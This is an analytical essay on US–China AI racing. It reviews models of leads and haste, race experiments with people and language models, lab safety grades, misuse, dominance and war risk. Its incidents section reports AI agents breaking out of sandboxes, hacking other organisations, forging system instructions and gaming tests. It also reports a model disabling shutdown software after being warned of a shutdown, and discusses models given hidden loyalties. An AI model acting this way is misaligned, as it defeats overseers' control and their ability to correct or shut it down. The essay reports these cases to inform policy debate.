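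Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a clear lead can be more dangerous than a tie. In their model, two states learn about a dangerous technology over time. Each can wait until it understands the technology better or deploy it early and risk a disaster that harms both. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the follower is weak, the follower holds back and a clear lead is safer. A clear lead is more dangerous if hostility is high and the follower is fairly capable.

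A follower that is behind but still in contention may see a hasty deployment as its only chance to win. A follower with no hope of winning has little to gain from taking that risk, and one that has caught up can win without it.

This result is a problem for supporters of a longer lead, because China looks much more like the capable follower than the hopeless one. How far it applies depends on how bad each government thinks losing would be compared with a disaster that hits both countries. A longer lead also isn't necessarily worse. A very long one might discourage the follower altogether, so extending a lead from six months to 24 could have a different effect from extending it to nine.

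### What makes a lab hurry

The models so far do little to explain why competitors feel pressure to go fast. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026), Gan divides that pressure into parts and estimates the size of each.

Three identical labs each decide what share of their computing power to use for capabilities research. The race begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Faster research lets a lab finish sooner but leaves less time to learn how to make the systems safe. A catastrophe at any one lab wipes out what all three stand to gain.

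Gan takes the starting figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, in which the period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan then calculates how much a month's delay would have to reduce the danger for a racing lab to accept it. The delay would have to cut the cumulative hazard, which is the monthly danger added up over the whole period, by 0.083, or 8.3% a month in the paper's terms. This would lower a 75% chance of catastrophe to about 73%.

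The 8.3% is the sum of these amounts, with a little rounding:

- **Discounting, 0.25%.** A lab prefers its rewards sooner.
- **Shared hazard, 0.50%.** Each lab counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates, because the other two bear the rest.
- **Contest, 7.5%.** Arriving earlier improves a lab's chance of winning the commercial prize.

With *N* labs, a monthly discount rate *r*, a prize that makes up a share *π* of what the labs stand to gain, and a number *κ* for how strongly the prize depends on arriving early, the formula is

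required cut = *r* + (*N* − 1)*r* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

The calibration sets *N* = 3, *r* = 0.25%, *κ* = 0.075 and *π* = 0.5. At that *κ*, a lab that is a year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with a third if all three are level.

The contest looks overwhelmingly important partly because of how Gan set up the calculation. Gan assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capabilities research, then sets the strength of the contest high enough to explain that share. The 7.5% is the part that discounting and shared hazard don't explain, and nobody measured it by observing companies.

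How much of the extra risk comes from the contest is even less certain. In the model, the chance of catastrophe is 75% when the labs race and 6% when they choose their speed jointly. Removing the contest closes 91% of that gap if it is done first, but only 39% if the shared-hazard problem is removed first. The average is 65%, and it falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead. The model supports the view that competition for the prize is a major cause of haste, but does not show that it is always the largest.

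A company gets time to be careful from its lead over its nearest competitor, which may well be American. A longer lead over China does not end the race between the three American labs, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. If they are close together, each still has two rivals to fear even when the nearest Chinese lab is a year behind. In the model, the chance of catastrophe rises from 53% with two racing labs to 75% with three and 81% with four.

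Gan doesn't test what happens when one lab starts ahead, because all the labs in the paper are identical. Gan does test what happens if one lab slows almost to a stop on its own. The others slow only part of the way, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%.

In the model, requiring more safety work also makes labs race harder. If every lab has to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the share spent on capabilities research rises from 50% to 75%, which leaves less for customers, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%. Stafford and colleagues find that safety improvements can even increase the overall danger, because making the riskiest version of a technology somewhat safer can tempt rivals who had been avoiding it to use it.

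### People in a race

People may not behave as these models predict. In an experiment reported in July 2026, Fernández Domingos and Han paired people online and asked each to run a technology company (*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*).

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by one step and Unsafe by one and a half. Unsafe also paid more in that round, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and each later one. The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

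After a race, the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in it. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A winner in the 60% group who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds therefore faced a 30% risk.

Under these rules, two players who constantly cut corners do much worse than two who never do when the risk is high. In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 units each. Two who always choose Unsafe can expect about 61 units each at a maximum risk of 10%, 27 at 60% and 7 at 90%.

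The researchers recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs. Participants chose Unsafe 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, although the researchers had predicted before collecting the data that people would play more safely at 90%. A separate test of how much risk each person liked to take didn't predict their choices either. In the 10% group, which the researchers added later, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time, so people didn't ignore the risk completely.

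Fernández Domingos and Han found that the clearest predictor of an unsafe choice was the other player's last move. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it. Position also mattered. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, so players who had fallen behind took more risks.

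The result about position is much less secure than the title suggests. It is barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it loses significance (*p* = 0.11) when the analysis leaves out players' first moves. It disappears, or even reverses slightly, after a player has chosen Unsafe. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance or assigned positions at random. Players got ahead partly by choosing Unsafe, so it is hard to separate the effect of being ahead from the habits of the people who got there.

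Taken at face value, the experiment partly supports the premise, since leaders in a calm race became more careful. But every lead puts someone else behind, and people who were behind took more risks. The stronger finding, about the opponent's last move, suggests that a leader may stop being careful if a rival is reckless. The experiment is also weak evidence about shared catastrophe, because a setback hurt only the winner.

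### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) repeated the game with seven language models in place of people. Each model played 60 company roles, and the paper compared the first five rounds with those of 340 people.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
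| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, but the average doesn't show how much people varied. When the researchers grouped similar sequences of play, they found 11 common patterns. People used all 11, while every Claude Opus 5 game fell into one of two.

The models also responded to different things than people did. The best predictor of a person's next choice was the opponent's last move. For GPT-5-nano it was the distance between the players, and for two of the Gemini models it was the stated risk, which had made little difference to people. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the risk was low and almost never when it was high.

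Being behind had no consistent effect on how safely models played. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading and 33% when it was last. When the prompt described the company's executive as someone who liked risk, the model chose Unsafe 63% of the time when leading and 50% when last. Across the models that the researchers tested this way, changing the description from the most cautious to the boldest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points.

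Some models may not have followed the game. Pham and colleagues found that a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, could recall the rules 97% of the time but correctly updated the state of the race only 22% of the time. Language models are therefore poor substitutes for people in research on racing. The results also give little reason to assume that AI systems would ease off when ahead if companies let them make such decisions.

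### A lead has to be spent

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader uses its whole advantage for safety because it gains nothing from winning earlier or by a wider margin. It also knows how dangerous its AI is and wants to avoid a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues make similar assumptions. In Gan's model, arriving early has value, but the amount of safety work is fixed, so no lab can use a lead to do more of it.

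The models therefore show what a leader would do if it cared about safety and had no better use for its time, but real leaders may not meet those conditions. A company could also use its lead to earn revenue or get further ahead. Whether a particular company would resist that temptation depends on its incentives and rules.

Lengthening the lead through faster capabilities work also doesn't delay the Chinese lab. Suppose a Chinese lab will reach some dangerous level of capability in January 2029 and an American company will reach it in July 2028. More capabilities work at the American company brings its date forward to June. The lead grows from six months to seven, but the Chinese lab still reaches that level in January. The American company gains a month to study the dangerous system itself instead of a weaker predecessor.

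That month could be valuable, and Amodei's argument that stronger models reveal more about how alignment fails supports this kind of exchange. But the company has to hold the system back while it studies it. If it releases the system in June, the world has a month less to prepare. And if copying from the American model brings the Chinese date forward to December, a month of preparation is lost even if the company is careful.

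Someone who takes a capabilities job to lengthen the lead is betting that the company will slow down once it is ahead, even though slowing down would cost it money and its American competitors would still be advancing.

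## Compare the outcomes if the United States or China leads

A lead that gains time is worth having only if the right side holds it. People who say it would be worse for China to lead can mean that Chinese developers are more likely to lose control of their AI, that China is more likely to misuse it, or that lasting Chinese power would be worse to live under. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for the others. For example, a chatbot that explains how to make nerve gas can be misused even if it obeys every instruction, and a surveillance state needs AI it can control, so neither is good evidence that developers will lose control of their AI.

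### What labs publish about safety

Anthropic's case that Chinese labs are less careful relies mainly on two figures. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results, and none had published tests of whether their models help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a trick for getting round a model's safeguards), compared with 8% for American models.

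The jailbreak figures come from *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025 by NIST, the American standards agency. They cover one DeepSeek model, R1-0528, which is now old. NIST is part of a government that wants American AI to win, but bias is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. More importantly, a jailbreak test measures whether a model will help someone do harm on purpose, and it provides little evidence about whether the model would act against its developer.

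Newer figures also show that Chinese labs publish few safety results. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 of the 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. Only nine of the models had results by the day of launch. The percentage is hard to interpret because many of the releases must be minor versions, and SemiAnalysis gave no American figure. It is more worrying that no major Chinese developer had published tests of a frontier text model covering all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. The leading American companies do publish safety reports with some of their major models.

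The best direct comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven outside experts graded nine companies in July, on a scale from F (0 points) to A (4 points).

| Company | Overall score | Grade for existential safety |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F |
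| xAI | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F |

Mistral, a French company, came last. The three leading American companies score well above every Chinese company, but xAI scores below two of the Chinese companies, so it matters which American company wins. The experts graded largely from public documents, which favours companies that publish a lot. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) adds that Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI did not answer the institute's survey, and that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk.

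Concordia AI, a safety research group based in Beijing and Singapore, tests models from both countries. Its *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* found that in the third quarter of 2025, the risk from GPT and Claude models was low and stable, the risk from DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models had risen and then fallen, and xAI's Grok was getting worse on loss of control. By May 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but that safety against loss of control had stagnated. So the 94% figure may well be out of date, but there is less reason to think that the danger of losing control has shrunk.

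### How seriously China takes loss of control

The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* traces the Chinese government's warnings about this danger to an official framework from September 2024, which said that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself and seek power. In July 2026 Xi Jinping said that AI should always remain under human control. In September Zeng Yi told Communist Party officials in a party newspaper that nobody should deploy superintelligence until scientists have confirmed that people can control it. Zeng directs a safety institute under Beijing's city government and was one of the experts behind the July grades.

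Chinese companies have been slower. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that Chinese frontier labs generally treat safety as compliance with rules, and that regulators care most about political content. Several people told Asia Society that American chip restrictions make this worse by leaving labs less computing power for testing. In October 2025, AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* judged that no Chinese company that signed the 2024 Seoul summit's safety commitments had fulfilled them, though compliance elsewhere was patchy too. A year later ByteDance set up an alignment team and began recruiting ten researchers for it. The News International's *China’s ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive* says the company promised the team computing resources comparable to those of its frontier-model teams.

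China's government may be better placed than America's to stop a dangerous release. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment recalls that Chinese companies held models back for three to six months in 2023 while regulators worked out their first approvals. The tests regulators now require mostly concern political and social content, but Sheehan thinks they could use the same system against AI-enabled cyberattacks. The Chinese Communist Party also has a selfish reason to fear an AI it can't control, because it tolerates no rivals.

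But officials can stop only the problems they hear about, and people in an authoritarian system have good reasons not to report bad news. In Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, Kendra Schaefer expects that China would withhold information after a major AI incident, as it did with COVID-19. That would leave other countries less time to protect themselves.

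### Incidents on both sides

The worst known incidents have happened at American labs. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal.

Chinese labs report milder versions of the same behaviour. In *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Colville reviewed their technical papers and found examples throughout of agents gaming their tests, such as by looking for answers online. One DeepSeek model reached the code-sharing site GitHub after the company had blocked other routes. It also tried to forge official system instructions and brought down internal systems. None of the papers describes a break-in at another organisation.

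One possible reason is that the American agents are more capable. Another is secrecy, since Chinese rules require companies to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public. Z.ai used to keep a public list of software flaws its model had found, then took it down and said future findings would go to state databases. American disclosure isn't fully reliable either. The public heard about the Hugging Face break-in from Hugging Face before OpenAI published its own account.

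Chinese models have still had little independent testing. The Straits Times reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 got past a British government sandbox in August, but Colville knows of no outside evidence that a Chinese model has broken through a properly configured one. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group, tested DeepSeek's V4.1 in October and found it safer than earlier versions. However, V4.1 still disabled shutdown software in 39% of tests after being warned of a coming shutdown. When Fangcun explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, the figure fell to 2%. The model often seemed to detect that it was being tested, so it may behave differently in normal use.

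With equally capable models and equal pressure to release them, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would probably be somewhat less likely to lose control of their models than the leading Chinese labs, because they test more, publish more and employ more people to work on the problem. But a D+ is a poor grade for the precautions that matter most here, and all three, along with Meta, have weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approach danger limits.

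### Misuse by criminals and by governments

Weak safeguards mainly help criminals and terrorists. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test, also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. The results don't show that American safeguards work better, because the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure what the models could do.

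Chinese companies also tend to release open-weight models, whose safeguards any user can remove. *Red Lines* (2026), an American report on the security risks, counts at least seven Chinese developers of powerful open-weight models. Chinese developers reply that defenders can inspect and adapt open models. Hugging Face, for example, used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate the OpenAI break-in because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful.

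An American lead can delay this kind of misuse but not prevent it. When Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to its Mythos Preview model in April, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Anthropic points out that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, China's government would have had the first chance to use it, perhaps to get into American infrastructure. This is one of the stronger arguments for a lead, because a few months can be enough to repair software.

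Anthropic worries most about governments that no longer need people to do their policing. No government could afford to pay people to read every message. AI systems could read them all, combine them with camera footage and police records, and pick out people to punish, with few humans involved who might object. In Xinjiang, Chinese security agencies already use facial recognition, biometric records and communications monitoring against ethnic minorities. Better AI would make this surveillance cheaper and more thorough.

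The state's political aims also affect what Chinese regulators mean by AI safety. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes sample test questions, sold as a supplement to a national standard, that treat advocacy for human rights as a possible threat to state power. A Chinese company can therefore spend heavily on "safety" without making a loss of control any less likely. Much of the censorship seems aimed at a domestic audience. NIST found that another Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, was heavily censored in Chinese but relatively little in English, Spanish or Arabic.

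However, China doesn't have to lead in AI to repress its own people. It can still use a model seven months behind the frontier to read messages and match faces, and in Anthropic's own scenario of a close race, China gets much of its advantage from deploying slightly weaker models faster. An American lead might limit what China can do abroad and what surveillance technology it sells to other governments, but it would do much less for people in Xinjiang. The case for joining an American lab to prevent Chinese repression therefore depends on how much of that repression an American lead would prevent.

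The United States can misuse AI too. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually abandoned their bans on military work. Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its model because it was worried about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and then lost a contract. But the Future of Life Institute cites a reported link between Anthropic's AI and an American strike that reportedly killed around 120 children during the campaign against Iran. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said he did not know how the military had used the system, and that the use would not have crossed the company's red lines because a human made the final decision.

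Amodei accepts that democracies could turn AI-powered mass surveillance and propaganda on their own citizens. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that he considers such domestic use completely illegitimate and wants new laws or even a constitutional amendment against it. He would allow democracies to use the same tools against autocracies. The article also notes that Claude reaches government networks through Palantir, whose software American immigration officers use to track down migrants.

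Domestic repression is probably still the clearest difference between the two countries. American courts, newspapers and voters can challenge government abuses, and an American company could publicly refuse the Pentagon. The difference is less clear for people in other countries, whom American courts and voters do little to protect. How a government treats its own citizens is also an imperfect guide to how it would use its power abroad.

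### Power that lasts

Most dictatorships eventually weaken because soldiers refuse to fire on crowds, officials defect or successors change course. If AI took over enforcement, a regime might lose these weak points and last for a very long time. This is the most serious reason to care which government leads, because people could not reverse that outcome later.

But the same reasoning applies to the United States. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI could let a small group seize power even in an established democracy, because the group would no longer need thousands of people to cooperate. A head of government could deploy military AI that obeys him rather than the law. A few people inside a lab could make its models secretly loyal to them, and later models might inherit that loyalty if the earlier ones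 help to build them. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan, hack and persuade better than anyone who might stop it.

If one American company is 12 to 24 months ahead of everyone, its executives, or the officials who control them, have sole access to the most powerful AI for all that time. They could use the lead to proceed cautiously, as its supporters hope, but they could also use it to take over. Amodei similarly worries that autonomous weapons could leave too few "fingers on the button". Forethought recommends that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check models for hidden loyalties, and share access among several institutions. These safeguards would make an American lead safer, but a company could gain a lead without adopting them.

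Beijing makes its own version of this objection. When Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk called for slower development in September 2026, the state newspaper China Daily called it a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. A foreign ministry spokesman said that fearmongering and confrontation served nobody's interests. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports these replies and quotes Concordia's founder, Brian Tse, as saying that Chinese and American experts largely agree about the risks. China's state security minister has described advanced American models as a threat to Chinese infrastructure, much as Anthropic describes Chinese ones. Chinese state media have obvious reasons to say this, and it doesn't make China a safer leader. But the complaint that Americans have appointed themselves to set everyone's rules doesn't depend on who makes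 it, and people in many other countries could reasonably share it.

Predictions about what either government would do with such power decades from now are unreliable. Few people in 1975 would have foreseen the China of 1995, and American AI companies reversed their policies on military work in about two years. Supporters of an American lead can answer that if AI freezes political systems in place, the institutions that exist when it arrives will matter more than usual, and today's American institutions are freer than China's. This argument is reasonable, but it would be stronger if we knew how likely AI is to freeze political systems and whether American institutions would survive the transition.

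### If nobody controls the AI

A system that acts against its developers' intentions serves neither government, so the more likely such a system is, the less it matters which country leads.

Suppose that AI under human control is worth 100 points to the world if America leads and 60 if China leads, and that a loss of control is worth 0. These numbers are invented. If *p* is the chance of losing control, and is the same whoever leads, then

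advantage of an American lead = (1 − *p*) × (100 − 60)

America is already ahead, so racing harder only changes the odds that it stays ahead. If racing raises those odds from 80% to 90%, the average value of keeping control rises from 92 points to 96. The last column of the table shows how much extra risk of losing control would cancel that gain.

| Chance of losing control | Advantage of an American lead | Extra risk that cancels the gain from racing |
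|---|---|---|
| 5% | 38 points | 4.0 percentage points |
| 25% | 30 points | 3.1 percentage points |
| 50% | 20 points | 2.1 percentage points |
| 75% | 10 points | 1.0 percentage point |
| 90% | 4 points | 0.4 percentage points |

If a Chinese lead would be worth only 20 points, the figures in the middle column double, but as the risk rises, the advantage still shrinks by the same proportion. If there is a one in five chance that an American lead ends in rule by a small group, and that would be no better than a Chinese lead, the value of an American lead falls from 100 to 92 and every figure in the middle column falls by a fifth.

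The table assumes that both sides are equally likely to lose control, and changing that assumption changes the answer a lot. If the chance of losing control were 90% under a Chinese lead but 80% under an American one, an American lead would be worth 14 points more, not 4. Ten of those points would come from better safety and four from better government. So someone who thinks loss of control is likely can still have a good reason to want an American company to lead, but the reason has to be that the company is much better at keeping AI under control. The evidence for that is mostly the difference between a D+ grade and an F.

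## Judge whether seeking dominance prevents conflict or provokes it

Even if an American lead is better than a Chinese one, trying to extend it could cause a disaster. A Chinese government that expects to become unable to resist American demands might race harder, sabotage American data centres or start a war. Supporters of racing answer that a close race is more dangerous than a lopsided one. Much of the disagreement arises because people use "dominance" to mean both a lead of a year or two and military superiority that no rival could undo.

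### What counts as dominance

Dominance, also called hegemony, comes in degrees. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage. *Against racing to AGI* quotes his definition, a lead in technology and other areas large enough for "complete world domination". Even a state with that lead might suffer heavy losses in using it. *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* distinguishes a decisive advantage, which would almost certainly let a state get its way, from an overwhelming one, which would let it do so with almost no losses. A country that could defeat China but would lose several cities has a decisive advantage but not an overwhelming one.

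Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that AI must meet two conditions to give its first owner a decisive military advantage. The jump in capability must be sudden, because other states could match a gradual one or interfere before it was complete. The AI must also defeat nuclear deterrence, the threat of retaliation that keeps nuclear powers from attacking each other. Katzke and Futerman think the technology most likely to meet both conditions is superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly every mental task.

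Defeating nuclear deterrence would be very hard. The leader would have to disable submarines, mobile launchers and command systems before anyone could fire, or build a missile defence that let almost nothing through. One objection in Delaney's review is that even an early superintelligence might leave dozens of warheads ready to launch.

There are also reasons to doubt the sudden jump. *Against racing to AGI*, by the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, pictures AI advancing through numbered levels. A state at level 30 might be able to defeat its rival only if the rival were stuck at level 15, whereas people who favour racing tend to imagine some level at which AI defeats everything below it, including the level just before. Military strength also depends on having many weapons, which factories take time to build. The follower can also steal the leader's technology. Dung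 and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies' cybersecurity in 2025 at two or three on a five-level scale, where the top level would stop the best-resourced governments.

Recursive self-improvement is the best reason to expect a sudden jump, but it would also make a loss of control more likely, in which case no government would have the advantage.

### The case for a dominant leader

The idea that one dominant state can keep order is much older than AI. In the 1970s the economist Charles Kindleberger argued that the Great Depression was so long and deep because Britain could no longer stabilise the world economy and the United States was not yet willing to. Robert Gilpin and other political scientists developed this into hegemonic stability theory. The theory holds that a leading state gains so much from an orderly world that it will maintain one itself, for example by keeping markets open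 and lending in a crisis. Weaker states accept the arrangement because they benefit too and because a challenge would probably fail. In Gilpin's account, major wars break out when a rival has become almost strong enough to take over.

Applied to AI, the theory implies that a wide lead is safer than a narrow one. A country far ahead has time to be careful, and it can write safety rules and offer access to its technology to rivals that follow them. A rival with no realistic hope of winning has a reason to take the offer.

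Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential version of this case in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected the owners of superintelligence to have "complete dominance", so he wanted America to build it first. He also wanted a "healthy lead", so that America could use part of it for extra alignment work when AI was improving fastest. Washington would then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

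Amodei proposed something similar that October in *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and share the benefits with countries that supported it. He hoped for an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed and left America without a serious rival.

The history since 1991 gives some support to seeking a broad but limited lead, and almost none to seeking superiority that no one could resist. America led the world after the Cold War without a decisive strategic advantage, since Russia kept thousands of nuclear warheads and could still have destroyed American cities. Rivals could tolerate American leadership partly because the United States couldn't disarm them. The theory that dominance prevents conflict is also better at explaining how an established leader keeps order than how a country can safely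 become one.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) identifies other gaps in Aschenbrenner's plan. China would have to refrain from attacking while America built superintelligence. America would then have to frighten China into accepting its safety rules, or disarm and overthrow the Chinese government without unbearable losses. The plan also needs an American government that wants a safety regime. The Trump administration has announced that it wants "global AI dominance", but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned.

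### How the attempt can backfire

When a state arms itself for protection, its neighbours can't be sure that the weapons are only for protection, so they arm as well and everyone ends up less safe. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. The United States might want an AI lead purely to have time for safety research, but China would see the same chips, data centres and military contracts that it would see if the United States were planning to overthrow its government.

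Katzke and Futerman argue against racing from the racers' own assumptions. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage, and governments know it, China should regard an American project as a threat to its survival. China could keep up by stealing the research, in which case America gains little by racing. If American security prevents this, China's remaining option is to attack the project. Gathering the work in a few well-guarded places to prevent theft would also make it easier to attack.

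They see only three ways for America to race without a serious risk of war:

- China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it wouldn't be racing and America would have no need to.
- America might hide its progress. This is unlikely to work, because a project of that size needs huge data centres, a great deal of electricity and many researchers.
- China might think it had a good chance of winning. In that case the race would be so close that America would have no spare time for safety.

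This list omits the possibility that China understands the danger and expects to lose, but still judges an attack too risky because America would retaliate. Nuclear deterrence has prevented direct wars between great powers through many frightening shifts in technology. Katzke and Futerman answer that a government might expect to keep a strike limited, perhaps by using cyberattacks or conventional missiles. That is possible, but it shows only that war is one risk of racing, not that it is the likely result.

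Rendall and colleagues, two of whom wrote *Against racing to AGI*, are more doubtful about preventive war, in which a state attacks now because it expects to be weaker later. They reason that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack may not stop the rival's programme, and both countries have nuclear weapons. But they also note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take a similar risk if it could see that its rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. Taiwan adds to the danger because China claims it and it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

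Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the countries that were behind regularly turned to military force. But players don't face the consequences, and the designers decide how much a lead is worth, so the game is weak evidence about how likely a real attack would be.

A race could also lead to war by accident. Governments can't count AI capability the way they count missiles from satellite photographs, and each side might overestimate its own. If a country believes its rival's AI can find its hidden submarines, it may put its missiles on higher alert, even if the belief is wrong. That makes a false alarm more dangerous, especially if both sides have automated their defences to save time.

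Even if racing never leads to fighting, it encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for the two countries to share safety research. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because neither side wanted a rogue officer on the other side to start a war. Similarly, neither government today would gain from the other losing control of its AI. But alignment methods are harder to share than locks, because a model that does what its owners intend is also more useful to them, including to their armed forces. Each side will be less willing to share these methods if it fears the other's dominance.

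### The academic case against racing

*Against racing to AGI* argues that racing is bad even for the likely winner, both because it risks war and for two reasons related to safety. First, solving alignment would close off only one of the five routes to catastrophe that the paper lists. The others include a preventive war and deliberate misuse by whoever controls the AI. Second, racing undermines safety research. Much of that research consists of testing for danger, which helps only if developers can stop when a test goes badly, and a race makes it harder to stop. A race also leaves less time for research. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before a stronger one replaces it.

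Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then show how these points change the incentives. They score each outcome for each country, starting with the racers' view and revising it in three steps.

| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Racing is more dangerous than supporters think | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
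| Winning may not be decisive | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation brings further benefits | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. The last row is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, in which each country prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same.

How much trust does that take? If *q* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 5*q* and racing is worth 3*q* + (1 − *q*). Holding back is better when *q* is above one third. Katzke and Futerman also describe a trust dilemma, with scores of 10 if both hold back, 2 for racing alone, 1 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. On those scores, an 11% chance that the rival holds back is enough. (Their printed table has the 2 and the 0 the wrong way round, but the text makes the intended order clear.)

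The scores only rank the outcomes, so neither threshold is an estimate for the real world. The result also depends on the assumption that sharing the future with China is better than winning alone, which many supporters of racing reject. If the score for racing alone in the last row is raised from 3 to 6, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma again. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, similarly finds that adding existential risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation, but only if the risks are large enough to outweigh the prize.

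Even a government that takes the danger seriously could decide to race. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, American leaders think that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control. They also think that if America doesn't build it, there is a 20% chance that China will, which they consider as bad as losing control. A government concerned only with its own survival would go ahead unless it could bring the chance of China building superintelligence below 10%.

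*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains why fear of disaster may restrain governments less in this race than it did in the Cold War. In its model of a nuclear standoff, a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is larger than

*V* = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*

where *I* is the cost of striking, *D* is the damage if the strike fails and *π* is the chance that it succeeds. If *I* is 10, *D* is 1,000 and *π* is 0.9, the prize has to be worth about 122. If the damage doubles to 2,000, it has to be worth about 233. The more terrible the war, the stronger the reason to wait.

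In the paper's model of the AI race, one state's decision to wait does not reduce the chance of catastrophe, because its rival may cause one anyway. The severity of the catastrophe, *D*, therefore drops out of the calculation, and even a terrible one gives neither side a reason to stop.

That conclusion holds only if the rival would race regardless, which the academic critics deny. *Against racing to AGI* argues that a country is much less likely to race if its rival does not. In 2025 it found few signs of a full race, since governments were spending relatively little on frontier AI, researchers moved between countries and many labs gave their models away. Rendall and colleagues still held in October 2026 that China was not obviously trying to reach superintelligence first. America loosened its rules on some chip sales in January but tightened those on foreign data centres in November. This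 evidence gives some reason to think that the race is not yet inevitable, but weaker reason to think that China would slow down if America did.

### Deterrence by sabotage

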